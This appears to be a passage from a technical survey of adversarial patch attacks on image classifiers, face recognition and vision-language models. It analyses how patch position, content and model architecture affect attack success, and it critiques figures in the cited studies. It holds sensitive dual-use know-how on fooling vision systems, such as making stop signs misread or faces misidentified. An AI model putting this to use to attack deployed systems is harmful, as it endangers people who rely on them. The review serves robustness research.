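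The adversarial pattern can cause an error even when the model does not predict the target class. Pintor and colleagues also tested 127 models on images with randomly generated patches. Accuracy with these patches rose almost linearly with a model's accuracy on unpatched images, but the relation was looser with the optimised patches, so the optimised content had some effect of its own. Because they placed both kinds of patch at random positions, the comparison does not show how much an unoptimised patch could reduce accuracy at its most damaging position.

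The grey-rectangle search that forms the first stage of Wu and colleagues' attack can provide the missing control. Running it on PatchMap's images and counting the changed predictions would give a success rate for occlusion alone.

Even unoptimised content can do more than cover part of an image. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut ordinary objects out of photographs and pasted them at different positions in other photographs. They then ran object detectors, which locate and name objects, on the edited images. Moving the pasted object slightly could change how a detector labelled both that object and others in the image. A sweep with a picture of a real plate would therefore be a useful second control.

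### Discrepancies in the PatchMap figures

The paper gives several totals for the number of model runs. Ten patches at three sizes and 12,544 positions on 50,000 images would make 19 billion placements. The text reports only 110 million actual runs and attributes the reduction to processing images in batches and discarding placements that extend outside the frame. Neither step can explain the reduction, because batching does not change the number of runs and discarding leaves most placements in the test. Even the largest patch fits inside the frame at 7,744 of the 12,544 positions.

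The smaller release explains most of the difference. Two patches, three sizes and 2,000 images give 150.5 million placements, which matches the total of 1.5 × 10⁸ in the abstract. Excluding placements where the patch extends past the image edge leaves about 118 million, close to the 110 million in the text. The conclusion gives a third figure, "over" 100 million placements.

The researchers also misstate the patch area in places. They describe a 10 by 10 patch as covering about 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%. The correction makes the result more striking, since even a patch that small had a successful position on about 70% of images.

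Two other discrepancies matter more for the size of the position effect. The best-position rates of 84% and 94% are identical in the 50-image pilot and the main results. A rate of 84% on 50 images has a margin of error of about 10 points, so exact agreement for both patches would be a coincidence.

The confidence figures also conflict. For each image, the researchers recorded the largest fall in the true class's probability at any position, and for the full-size Plate these falls average 0.62. But the reported average falls are 0.63 for random placement and 0.69 for guided placement. No position can cause a larger fall than the worst position, so the two sets of figures must come from different images or different calculations. The 45-point gap in success rates draws on the same two experiments, so its exact size is uncertain.

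Testing more models could settle some of this. The researchers plan a second release with 6.5 billion predictions and several kinds of network, but the journal version still lists it as future work.

### Ordinary stickers on faces

*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) leaves the content of ordinary cartoon stickers unchanged and searches for places on a face where a sticker makes a face-recognition model name the wrong person. The sticker can go on areas such as the cheeks and forehead, but not over the eyes or mouth. This rule reduces the most obvious kind of occlusion, though a sticker on the cheek still hides skin and shading that the model may use.

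They first tested one sticker against FaceNet at every permitted position on 1,000 faces from each of two public datasets, LFW and CelebA. Among attackable faces, those where at least one position fooled the model, the successful positions formed clusters on 96.5% in LFW and 97.8% in CelebA. Most of these faces had a single cluster (58.7% and 61.2% of attackable faces), and the rest had several. As they moved the sticker away from the best position in a random direction, the model's probability for the wrong identity gradually fell and its probability for the right one rose.

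Some clustering is expected, because moving a sticker by one pixel leaves most of the covered area unchanged. The paper gives no numerical rule for what counts as a cluster. Clustering can make it useful to search near a position that already works, but on more than a third of attackable faces, such a search could settle in one cluster and miss a better one.

The clusters' location varied from face to face. With the first sticker, 28.5% of successful attacks used the area between the eyebrows, 17.4% the forehead and 14.1% the chin, while about 20% used each cheek. These shares are not adjusted for the size of each area, so they understate the vulnerability of a small area with a large share.

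In a separate test, the researchers measured the most a single sticker could achieve by trying a different sticker at every permitted position and 30 angles on LFW faces, stopping at the first success. It fooled FaceNet on 79.5% of faces, SphereFace on 67.3% and CosFace on 73.9%, taking 11,600 to 13,100 model runs per face on average. Their own search, which exploits the clusters, reached 76.3%, 64.1% and 69.8% with about 500 to 600 runs. These rates are within about 4 points of the maximum on every model. PatchMap's segmentation rule fell much further short of its best-position rate, but it could not query the target model as this search did.

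### Patterns made for one position

Unlike a shop-bought sticker, an optimised pattern often has an original position. In their 2022 study of joint optimisation, Wei and colleagues examined 1,000 face images and made patches near features such as the eyes, eyebrows and mouth, allowing an overlap of at most 30 pixels. The patterns came to resemble the nearby features. A patch beside the left eye looked like an eye of a different shape, and one on an eyebrow looked like a changed eyebrow.

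This may explain why the finished patterns worked mainly near the spot on the face where the researchers had made them. A false eyebrow next to the real one may change how the model measures the face, but on the chin it is just an odd mark. The model's confidence in the wrong identity also fell steadily as the patch moved away from that spot. The paper shows this in maps of individual faces and does not give an average distance at which the patches stop working.

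Sweeping a pattern that was optimised at one position produces a map that peaks at that position, even if the model is more vulnerable elsewhere. PatchMap largely avoids this problem because Pintor and colleagues trained its patches at many positions. But they trained only within 68 pixels of the centre, a range that includes 61% of the positions where a full-size patch fits in the frame. Lower success near the edges could reflect this limit as well as the greater distance from the object.

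### Weak positions on different face models

In 2023, Wei and colleagues ran sweeps of patch positions on 100 LFW faces before developing DOPatch, an attack that searches for regions instead of single positions. They used four face classifiers trained with different loss functions and turned the successful positions on each face into a smooth probability map. The maps for different models overlapped on all 100 faces. The researchers call the overlap partial and show it in plots, but they don't report its size.

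DOPatch uses this overlap to attack a model through a surrogate. A network takes a face image and produces a probability distribution p over positions and angles, built from five bell-shaped curves so that it can cover several clusters. Training on the surrogate maximises

E[ L(θ) − λ·log p(θ) ]

where θ is the placement, L is the surrogate's loss and E is the average over placements drawn from p. The second term rewards a spread-out distribution, which stops p from shrinking to a single point. The researchers set its weight λ to 0.1.

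They then used the distribution against other models in four ways. The table gives the success rates for an ordinary sticker on 1,000 LFW faces, with FaceNet as the surrogate. The last row shows the search from the sticker study, which uses no surrogate.

| Method | FaceNet | SphereFace | MobileFaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position, no queries | 72.6% | 23.1% | 52.4% | 12.7% | 17.5% |
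| Random draws from p | 83.5% | 36.6% | 83.4% | 28.1% | 35.7% |
| Search within the range of p | 84.3% | 44.5% | 90.6% | 36.7% | 47.4% |
| Adjusting p to the target | 83.0% | 61.9% | 96.2% | 53.2% | 65.5% |
| Search without a surrogate | 42.2% | 31.3% | 65.9% | 43.7% | 61.6% |

A single position transfers badly. The average position worked on 72.6% of faces on FaceNet but on only 12.7% on ArcFace. Regions transfer better, but the benefit depends on the target. On MobileFaceNet, searching within FaceNet's weak regions was very successful and took an average of 73 queries per face. On ArcFace and CosFace, the same search did worse than searching without a surrogate. This may be partly because it used fewer queries, 895 on ArcFace compared with 1,743 for the search without a surrogate. But if FaceNet's weak regions had closely matched ArcFace's, confining the search to them should have saved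 queries without lowering the success rate.

Wei and colleagues also repeated the attack with other fixed patterns, including random noise and an adversarial pattern made with Karmon and colleagues' LaVAN method. This is close to the control that PatchMap lacks. When they adjusted the distribution to the target, the adversarial pattern fooled CosFace on 96.7% of faces and the noise on 29.9%. On MobileFaceNet, the noise did better, succeeding on 86.1% of faces compared with 64.8% for the adversarial pattern. High success at a well-chosen position is therefore weak evidence that the pattern itself is adversarial.

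The same seems to hold for photographs of objects. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, they used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and again optimised only the placement of a fixed pattern. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 27.5%, a relative loss of 60%, with an average of 245 queries per image. PatchMap's 84% came from other patterns and far more attempts, so the two figures do not measure the advantage of adversarial content, but they suggest that a large part of PatchMap's best-position rate might not depend on such content.

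### Content that can change with position

A sweep measures L(p, θ) for one pattern p at every placement θ. An attacker who optimises new content for each placement scores F(θ), which is never below the swept score. A sweep can therefore only underestimate such an attacker, and may do so by different amounts at different positions. In the earlier two-by-two example, sweeping pattern A gives 0.5 at position 1 and 0.3 at position 2, which makes position 1 look more vulnerable. With the best content at each position, the scores are 0.5 and 0.9, so position 2 is more vulnerable.

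The maximum in the sticker study also applies only to the sticker used. For about 20% of the LFW faces, no placement of the second sticker fooled FaceNet, but another pattern might have.

Optimising new content for each position could also make position matter less. If an attacker could find a successful pattern for almost any position, the strong and weak areas on a sweep's map would mostly reflect the pattern used, and a fixed-position attack would be almost as effective as one that also optimised placement. If the attack stayed weak at some positions whatever the content, the weakness would be due to the model and the image. To tell which is the case, an experimenter would have to optimise a new patch at each position on at least a coarse grid.

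## Comparisons of vulnerable positions across models and images

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, optimised a new patch at every position on a coarse grid, which a sweep does not do. Their maps therefore show where a model is weak when the patch's content can adapt to its position. They compared ResNets with vision transformers. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image so that each layer combines neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token, and lets every token use information from every other.

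### A new patch at each of 196 positions

Published models often differ in training as well as architecture, and training alone can change how vulnerable a model is. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a single patch fooled a small ResNet on 51.3% of images when they trained it with weight standardisation, and on 71.1% when they added group normalisation. For the main comparison, they therefore trained two ResNets with the same recipe as two versions of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone. The models in each pair had similar accuracy on unpatched images, with 78.8% for ResNet50 and 79.9% for DeiT-small, and 69.4% for ResNet18 and 72.2% for DeiT-tiny.

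The adversarial patch measured 16 by 16 pixels, the size of one tile and 0.5% of the image. Each patch was optimised for 10,000 gradient steps, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Averaged over all positions, the attack succeeded on 30.6% of images for ResNet50 against 61.5% for DeiT-small, and on 39.4% for ResNet18 against 63.3% for DeiT-tiny.

Success was highest in the centre of the maps for both ResNets and fell towards the edges, while the maps for both DeiTs showed similar success everywhere. Each average covers 19,600 attacked images, which would be 100 for each of the 196 positions if spread evenly. The rate at a single position would then have a margin of error of up to 10 points, so only the broad pattern on a map is reliable.

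ImageNet photographs usually show their subject in the middle, so a central patch is also closest to the subject. To separate the effect of patch position from that of object position, Gu and colleagues attacked ResNet18 on photographs with the main object in a corner. Attacks at central positions still succeeded much more often. They also attacked DeiT-tiny on photographs with the object exactly in the centre, and success rates still varied little with patch position. They concluded that the central weakness comes from the ResNet's architecture rather than the objects' positions.

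The test rules out the object's location in the attacked image as an explanation, but the training data may still play a role. Both networks learned from photographs of mostly centred objects, and a ResNet might learn from these to rely on the centre. The DeiTs learned from the same photographs without developing the pattern, so the data alone cannot explain it, though data and architecture together might. Training a ResNet on photographs with objects spread evenly over the frame would show whether the data contribute.

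### Corner and centre in published models

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) provide an independent check in *Give Me Your Attention*, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They optimised a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner and then another in the centre. The table gives each model's accuracy under their attack. For the transformers, the figures are for the variant aimed at the class token.

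| Model | No attack | Patch in corner | Patch in centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 13.1% | 11.7% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel input | 82.0% | 40.6% | 45.9% |

Moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet50's accuracy by another 18 points but made little difference to the transformers. ViT-B's result reveals little about the effect of position, because its accuracy was already near zero with the patch in the corner. The accuracy of the two DeiT models could have fallen further but did not.

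The patch position used in a benchmark can change which model looks safer. ResNet50 was more robust than the 384-pixel DeiT-B to a corner patch but less robust to a central one. This is not an equal comparison of the architectures, because the patch covers only 0.17% of DeiT-B's larger input image.

The measured effect of patch position also depends on the strength of the attack. Under a simpler gradient attack, DeiT-B kept 36.0% accuracy against the corner patch and 44.2% against the central one, a gap of 8 points. The stronger attack nearly removed that gap, but widened the gap on ResNet50 from 14 points to 18. Some of the apparent variation across positions on DeiT-B therefore came from the search for patch content, not from the model.

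### Central pixels and padding in convolutional networks

Gu and colleagues suggest that a ResNet is weakest in the centre because central pixels affect more of its neurons. For example, suppose that each layer replaces every value in a row of five pixels with the sum of itself and its immediate neighbours. After one layer, the middle pixel has influenced three values and an end pixel two. After three layers, 25 routes lead from the middle pixel to the outputs, compared with 13 from an end pixel. On a five-by-five image the counts are squared, giving 625 routes from the centre and 169 from a corner. A ResNet averages its final layer over all positions, so a pixel with more routes can have more influence on the answer. The count indicates only a tendency, because trained filters do not weight all routes equally.

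The edges also differ because of padding, the border that a convolutional network adds so that its filters can reach the edge of the image. Most networks fill this border with zeros. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, trained small ResNets on CIFAR10 with four kinds of padding and recorded where successful attacks changed the image most. They used whole-image noise, so their results apply to patches only indirectly.

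When the change to each pixel was limited separately, the noise was fairly even across the image except in the outermost pixels, next to the padding. Two gradient-based attacks changed these pixels more than the rest of the image, while Square, which uses random search, changed them less. Padding evidently affects how easy the edge is to attack, but it does not simply make the edge safer.

Circular padding offers a way to test the route-counting explanation. It joins each edge to the opposite one, so every pixel in the five-pixel example has the same number of routes. If routes were the whole explanation, attacks on a circularly padded network should not favour the centre. But when Gavrikov and Keuper limited the total size of the noise, which let the attack concentrate it, the noise gathered in the centre with circular padding too. This may be because CIFAR10 objects are nearly always centred.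 A more direct test would be to repeat Gu and colleagues' patch map on a circularly padded ResNet, using images with off-centre objects.

### Attention and the flat map

In a transformer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. A score Z_ij measures how well the query of token i matches the key of token j, and the network turns the scores into weights:

α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik)

Token i then becomes the average of all the values, weighted by these weights. DeiT-small has 197 tokens, one for each of the 196 tiles and a class token that collects the evidence for the final answer. If all scores are equal, every token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If a patch then raises the score of its own key by 10 for every query, its weight becomes e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 196), or about 99%, so a single tile can dominate the average for every token in the layer.

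The formula does not include distance, so a tile in the corner can reach the class token in one step, just as a tile in the centre can. Gu and colleagues conjecture that this explains the flat maps. Lovisotto and colleagues showed that a single token can have distant effects in DETR, a transformer-based object detector. A patch near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image, lowered one version's detection score from 54.4 to 2.1. When they replaced only the targeted token with its value from the unpatched image, the score rose to 48.9.

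Other results link the transformers' high vulnerability to attention. On attacked images, the pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the patch 8.3% of the time for DeiT-small and 0.17% of the time for ResNet50, compared with 0.5% by chance. Gu and colleagues also evened out the attention weights by dividing the scores by a constant, which made DeiT more robust with little loss of accuracy. In the example above, dividing by 2 cuts the patch's weight from 99% to 43%. Mixer, a network that uses tiles but no attention, was about as robust as a ResNet, with an attack success rate of 31.4%. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks.

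These rates are all averages, and Gu and colleagues did not publish position maps for Mixer or Swin, so it remains open whether attention also explains why DeiT's map is flat. A central peak in Swin's map would suggest that local processing produces the peak.

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result by choosing positions instead of mapping them. Its attack normally picks the tile that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, but on DeiT models a random tile came within 2.64 points of the best strategy. Random choice did not work well on ResNets, where the attack needed a saliency map to find the pixels that most influence the output.

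### Alignment with the transformer's grid

Even when the map is flat, a finished patch may not work everywhere. Karmon and colleagues found that a one-pixel shift could disable a patch on a convolutional network, and Gu and colleagues later repeated the test on both architectures. The table gives the success rate after they moved finished patches in one direction. A move of 16 or 32 pixels puts the patch exactly over another tile.

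| Model | Original position (average) | 1 pixel | 16 pixels | 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.6% | 0.06% | 0.31% | 0.48% |
| DeiT-small | 61.5% | 0.27% | 8.43% | 4.26% |
| ResNet18 | 39.4% | 0.22% | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3% | 2.54% | 29.15% | 18.19% |

A transformer processes every tile with the same weights, so a patch moved exactly onto another tile produces nearly the same token. A one-pixel shift splits the pattern between tiles and produces different tokens. Gu and colleagues describe the aligned patches as still "highly effective", which is true only in comparison with the unaligned ones. On DeiT-small, moving a patch by one tile cut its success rate by about six-sevenths, and moving it by two tiles cut it further. Even aligned positions are not interchangeable, because the transformer adds a code for position to each token and the surrounding tiles change.

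The same pattern appeared with patches of 112 by 112 pixels, which cover a quarter of the image. On DeiT-small, the success rate was 34.5% after a shift of 16 pixels, compared with 5.25% after a shift of 4 pixels. On ResNet50, it was about 6% after either shift.

Off-grid positions hinder an attacker much less if the attacker can optimise new content for them. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions regardless of the grid, the success rate on DeiT-small was 47.9%, compared with 61.5% for patches aligned with the grid. An unaligned patch of this size covers only part of each of the two or four tiles it overlaps, which probably explains the 14-point difference.

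For a finished patch on a transformer, the score peaks every 16 pixels and is low in between. A joint optimisation that moves the patch by a pixel or two at a time, or follows the bilinear gradient, will therefore tend to stay on the peak where it began. Moving the patch in steps of a whole tile would avoid this.

### Salient positions and patches trained for random placement

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) report a result that seems to conflict with strong position effects. They made universal, targeted patches for a ResNet50 and tested each on 512 ImageNet images. They trained the patches at the most salient position in each image, at the least salient, or at random positions, then tested each kind of patch at all three kinds of position. The table gives the average success rates for 15 target classes of medium difficulty.

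| Placement in training | Tested at most salient | Tested at random | Tested at least salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Fendley and colleagues report that placing patches at salient positions gave only a slight gain, which was not statistically significant. They advise attackers against calculating saliency, since random placement in both training and testing works nearly as well. For patches trained at random positions, testing at salient rather than random positions gained 1 point for the 15 easiest target classes, 6 for the middle ones and 8 for the 15 hardest.

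They do not describe their significance test, and their table suggests a larger effect than their summary. Success rates for randomly trained patches were 13 points higher at the most salient positions than at the least salient ones, and 19 points higher for the hardest classes. Success rates also varied widely between target classes, with a standard deviation of about 15 points among the hardest, which can mask a real gain. Comparing each patch with itself at different positions would be a more sensitive test.

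More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that patches trained at the least salient positions succeeded there 88.5% of the time, as often as patches trained for the most salient positions succeeded at theirs. The two rates were also close for the hardest classes, at 49.7% and 47.5%. Saliency made almost no difference when the patch's content suited the type of position.

This is compatible with the strong position effects in image-specific attacks. An image-specific patch can exploit the exact pixels around it, while a patch trained at random positions on many images cannot depend on specific surroundings. Fendley and colleagues studied attackers who know nothing about the scene, and note that an attacker who does know it could optimise content and location together.

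Choosing a position by saliency is also only a guess at the best one. In PatchMap, which also used patches trained at random positions, the segmentation rule achieved only a small part of the gain available from the best position. A rule that predicts good positions poorly will produce a small gain even where the best positions are far better than average.

### Three causes of a position effect

Fendley and colleagues expected patches at salient positions to work because they would cover the most important evidence for the correct class and replace it with evidence for the target class. Many studies measure these two effects together, often along with how well a pattern fits its original position, although each can be tested separately.

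The effect of hiding the object can be measured as the error rate with a plain or unoptimised patch of the same size. This effect is probably small for patches the size of one tile. Gu and colleagues applied 15 natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen tiles. Corrupting four tiles hardly affected either architecture, and corrupting 32 of the 196 changed only 1.8% of DeiT-small's answers and 3.7% of ResNet50's. Some of these corruptions leave part of the content visible, so a grey tile might do slightly more damage. An attack also doesn't need to hide the object, since Karmon and colleagues caused targeted errors with patches that covered none of the main object.

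Some positions have more influence over the model's features, whatever the image shows there. Measuring this influence requires optimising new content at every position and accounting for the errors that a plain patch causes there. Gu and colleagues' map of ResNet18 on photographs with the object in a corner comes closest to this, because the patches were tiny and the central ones were usually away from the object. Placing patches by saliency is a poorer test because salient pixels often lie on the object, so a patch there also hides it.

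An experimenter can test how much a patch's content depends on its position by moving a finished patch and comparing it with a new one made for the new position. On DeiT-small, a finished patch moved one pixel off the grid succeeded on 0.27% of images, while patches made for random positions succeeded on 47.9%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the pattern no longer fitting, rather than from the position itself. Sweeping an image-specific patch across the image would have made almost all of it look safe.

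### Newer transformers and vision-language encoders

Work on CLIP gives another reason to doubt that all tiles in a transformer are equivalent. Some transformers develop a few tokens with abnormally large values. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to move these outliers to chosen tiles by altering a few neurons. Moving them onto misleading text in a photograph made CLIP much less likely to name the written word instead of the object. The result suggests that an outlier token loses the content of its tile. An adversarial patch on such a tile might therefore have little effect, unless the patch changed where the outliers formed. The experiment did not test optimised patches.

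Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, report far larger position effects on transformers than Gu and colleagues found. They trained a generator to make targeted patches and placed them at random, in the centre, or at the peak of a Grad-CAM map computed on a surrogate ResNet-50. Grad-CAM marks the regions that most support a given class. With 32 by 32 pixel patches on ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded in 2.7% of cases at random positions, 96.7% in the centre and 98.4% at the Grad-CAM peak.

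These figures are weak evidence about the model. The training procedure places patches at the Grad-CAM peak, so patches at random positions may fail because their content does not suit those positions. The results are also inconsistent. For 64 by 64 pixel patches on ViT-B/16, the main results give 79.9% in the centre and 87.9% at random positions. A later table reports the same accuracy before the attack and the same Grad-CAM result, but gives 99.9% and 97.9%, so the gap between positions almost disappears.

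Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *InfraPatch*, using vision-language models adapted to infrared images. They tried to make each model report a giraffe in 300 synthetic infrared pictures by adding a grey-scale patch covering 5% of the image. Their method tries five random positions, optimising the patch's content for ten steps at each, and stops if one succeeds. Otherwise, it continues from the most promising position for up to 290 more steps. The baseline optimises the content for up to 300 steps at one random position.

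| Model | One random position | Best of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.5% | 95.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 75.7% | 86.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.9% | 100% |

The search removed 58% of the baseline's failures on CLIP and 42% on BLIP-2. On LLaVA-1.5, the baseline had no failures to remove. Unoptimised grey patches never produced the target, a giraffe, whether they were placed at random or in the centre, so hiding part of the picture cannot explain the targeted successes.

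Hu and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to position, because the search could use up to 340 steps and the baseline 300. The extra attempts are less of a problem than usual, because every attempt starts from a grey-scale copy of the image and repeating it at the same position would give much the same result. Most of the benefit of five attempts therefore probably comes from using five different positions.

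Part of that benefit may still come from how the patch lines up with the model's grid. This version of CLIP divides images into 14-pixel tiles, and a 50-pixel patch completely covers four, six or nine of them, depending on its alignment. Hu and colleagues did not separate positions by alignment. Repeating the comparison with every candidate aligned to the grid would show how much of the gain depends on the image content at each position.

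## Experiments with full access to the model

An attacker with a copy of the model can follow the gradient to improve every pixel of a patch, so white-box attacks optimise content in much the same way. They differ mainly in how they choose the patch's position. Some alternate between updating the content and moving the patch, as Rao and colleagues did when they shifted it by two pixels between content updates. Others learn a distribution of good positions, use a plain grey patch to pick one, or train a network to choose one. The reported gains depend heavily on the baseline, which may be a fixed position, a random one or one found by another search.

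### Moth-shaped patches with a learned position

Yakura and colleagues wanted patches that a driver would overlook, such as a moth sitting on a road sign. They made the patches with a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a small picture, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from photographs of Costa Rican moths. The generator's loss has one term that falls when the discriminator classifies the picture as a real moth, and another that falls when the target classifier assigns the attacker's chosen class to an image with the moth pasted on it. They first trained the generator without the classifier until it produced moth-like pictures.

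They then compared two ways of placing the moth. The first draws its location and rotation at random throughout training, as in expectation over transformation. The second samples them from a distribution that it adjusts by policy gradient. In each round, the program pastes a batch of moths at a batch of sampled placements and records the classifier's loss on the target class. It updates the generator using the gradient of that loss and makes placements that beat the batch average more likely. Early in training, the moths have to be effective over a wide area. As the distribution narrows, their content can specialise to fewer placements.

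The first attack tried to make a road-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit of 80. With moths of 128 by 128 pixels, a quarter of the image, learned placement produced 100 successful images in 753 iterations (about 6 minutes), while random placement took 5,340 iterations (about an hour). The saving in iterations therefore did not come from doing more work in each one. With moths of 32 by 32 pixels, the attack produced no successful images in 20,000 iterations.

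Yakura and colleagues then attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 50 tasks from a 2017 competition. Each task pairs a photograph with a target class, and a method solved it by producing 100 successful images within 50,000 iterations. With perturbations of 32 by 32 pixels, about 1% of the image, learned placement solved 5 tasks and random placement solved none. This is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good methods would split five tasks 5–0 one time in 16. With perturbations of 128 by 128 pixels, learned placement solved 49 of the 50 tasks and produced 91 successful images on the remaining one.

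This way of counting successes favours learned placement. Once the distribution has narrowed around a position that works, most draws give another success, so the 100 images can show similar moths in almost the same place, as the published examples for each photograph do. With random placement, the 100 successes have to come from scattered positions.

The experiment also did not include a fixed-position attack for comparison. Making content for a single position is an advantage in itself, so part of the gain may come from settling on one position, whether or not it is a good one. Yakura and colleagues offer some evidence that the positions were good, with example images in which the moths ended up near the regions that Grad-CAM marked as most important. They do not compare this with how often a random position would fall there.

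### The cost of moving a finished patch

Yakura and colleagues tested whether the moths still worked elsewhere by pasting each successful one at ten random positions and counting how often the classifier still gave the target class. Moths trained for random placement kept working more often than moths with a learned position. At 64 by 64 pixels, their success rate was roughly comparable to that of Brown and colleagues' original patch, which succeeded about 20% of the time when it covered 3% of the image. Moths with a learned position worked mainly near that position, and the working area was especially limited for small moths.

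Yakura and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to give up some peak success to make a patch that still works when moved, because a patch has a limited number of pixels. Every pixel can suit the surroundings when the patch only has to work at one position, but optimising for many positions means giving up features that help at one and do harm at others.

A position can suit an attack even if a patch made elsewhere fails when moved there. On DeiT-small, Gu and colleagues' finished patches failed when moved out of line with the model's grid, but patches newly made for such positions often worked. Yakura and colleagues' maps of where a finished moth image works therefore reflect that image more than the classifier.

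The trade-off is milder for universal patches. Fendley and colleagues trained some for the least salient positions, and these patches still succeeded in most cases when placed at random positions. A pattern trained on many images cannot rely on the exact pixels around it, so moving it probably weakens it less. Fendley and colleagues also found that patches generally worked best when the attacker used the same placement rule in training and testing.

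An attacker who edits a digital file can place the patch at an exact pixel position and optimise it for peak success there. A printed patch has to tolerate some error in placement. Hanfeld and colleagues, who attack drones, add small random changes to each chosen placement during optimisation. The content then has to work in a small area around that placement, which lowers the attack's success less than making it work across the whole image.

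### Choosing a position with a grey rectangle

Wu and colleagues' Rectangular Occlusion Attack first finds the position where a plain grey rectangle most increases the loss on the true label, then optimises the rectangle's content there. A faster version tries the rectangle only where the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is largest.

Li and Ji tested the full grey search and the faster version on faces, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs, and the full search did better by at most 2.2 percentage points. On 470 face images, the full search took 249 seconds and the faster version took 129. Since the faster, rougher search did almost as well, trying more grey positions would probably not improve the attack much. Any larger improvement would have to come from a better way of judging positions.

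Covering part of an image with a grey rectangle shows how much the model's prediction worsens without that part. This is relevant to an untargeted attack, which only has to stop the model from giving the correct answer, but it reveals little about where a pattern could produce a particular wrong answer. Li and Ji's results partly fit this explanation. They compared the attack with LaVAN, Karmon and colleagues' method, which they describe as training patterns at random locations. On traffic signs and ImageNet, with patches covering 1% to 5% of the image, the grey search beat LaVAN in every untargeted test and lost to it in every targeted one. On faces, however, it beat LaVAN in both kinds of test.

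*InfraQR* uses a grey square partly to make its comparisons fairer. After finding a position on the edge of an infrared image, it uses that position for all four attacks it compares, so differences in their results come from the patches' structure and optimisation. To measure the value of position, an experiment must instead use one method of making content and vary how the position is chosen. Li and Ji ran such an experiment with a generator.

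### A generator for content and position

Li and Ji's Generative Dynamic Patch Attack trains one network to generate both a patch's content and its position for any input image. An encoder turns the image into a list of features. One output layer then produces the patch's coordinates, and another produces its pixel values. Because both layers use the same features, the content can suit the position generated for that image.

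The program then shifts the pattern and its mask to the chosen coordinates by bilinear sampling, which keeps every step differentiable. Training can therefore use the gradient of the classifier's loss to update the pixel values, the coordinates and the shared encoder together, raising the loss on the true label. After training, the network attacks a new image in a single forward pass.

The attack succeeds much more often when the pattern shifts along with the mask. Li and Ji also tried a simpler design in which the network generates a pattern the size of the whole image and the moving mask reveals part of it. With patches covering 1% of a face image, the success rate fell from 46.3% to 24.9%. On ImageNet it fell from 96.3% to 63.8%. Li and Ji suggest that the larger pattern is harder to optimise because it has about 95 times as many pixel values. The moving mask also exposes a different part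 of the pattern at each position, which probably makes learning harder.

The table shows the attack success rates of the generator and the two earlier methods. The full grey search represents the Rectangular Occlusion Attack. The last two columns show results for the same kind of generator, first with random positions and then with learned ones. The face classifier distinguishes between ten people and was trained on part of the VGGFace dataset.

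| Test | Patch area | LaVAN | Grey search | Generator, random position | Generator, learned position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, untargeted | 1% | 31.9% | 38.3% | 35.4% | 46.3% |
| VGGFace, untargeted | 2% | 42.7% | 64.5% | 58.8% | 76.4% |
| VGGFace, untargeted | 5% | 56.3% | 86.0% | 82.7% | 88.4% |
| VGGFace, untargeted | 10% | 92.0% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Traffic signs, targeted | 5% | 80.9% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 77.5% |
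| ImageNet, targeted | 1% | 86.3% | 81.1% | 79.3% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 5% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 10% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Li and Ji ran 24 comparisons across the three datasets, four patch sizes and two kinds of attack. The generator with learned positions had the highest rate in 20 of them. It lost three of the other four by 0.1 points, at rates above 99%. In the fourth, which used targeted attacks on traffic signs with 5% patches, LaVAN led by 3.4 points.

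Many of the comparisons cannot show a gain from optimising the patch's position because every method in them nearly always succeeds. On ImageNet, all the success rates for the two larger patch sizes are between 96.6% and 99.9%. The most informative tests use small patches on faces, where the success rates are far from both 0% and 100%.

The largest gap in the table is 34 points, between the generator and LaVAN with 2% patches on faces. The same generator with random positions beats LaVAN by 16 points, and learning the position adds the other 18. Li and Ji gave LaVAN and the grey search 50 optimisation steps on each image, but trained the generator beforehand with 30 passes over 3,178 face images. That training could produce better content wherever the patch is placed.

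The 12-point lead over the grey search also has two possible explanations. Searching with a grey rectangle may find worse positions than the generator does, or the 50 steps may produce worse content. Running the 50-step search at the generator's positions would separate the two.

Li and Ji also report that their trained generator attacked all 470 test faces in 2.8 seconds, about 47 times faster than the quicker grey search. This figure excludes training time, so the generator is faster overall only for an attacker with many images to alter.

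### Gains over random and fixed positions

With the same kind of generator, learned positions beat random ones in all 24 comparisons. The gains ranged from 0.1 points on ImageNet with the largest patches to 17.6 points on faces with 2% patches. On ImageNet with 1% patches, the gain was 4.7 points for untargeted attacks and 10 for targeted ones.

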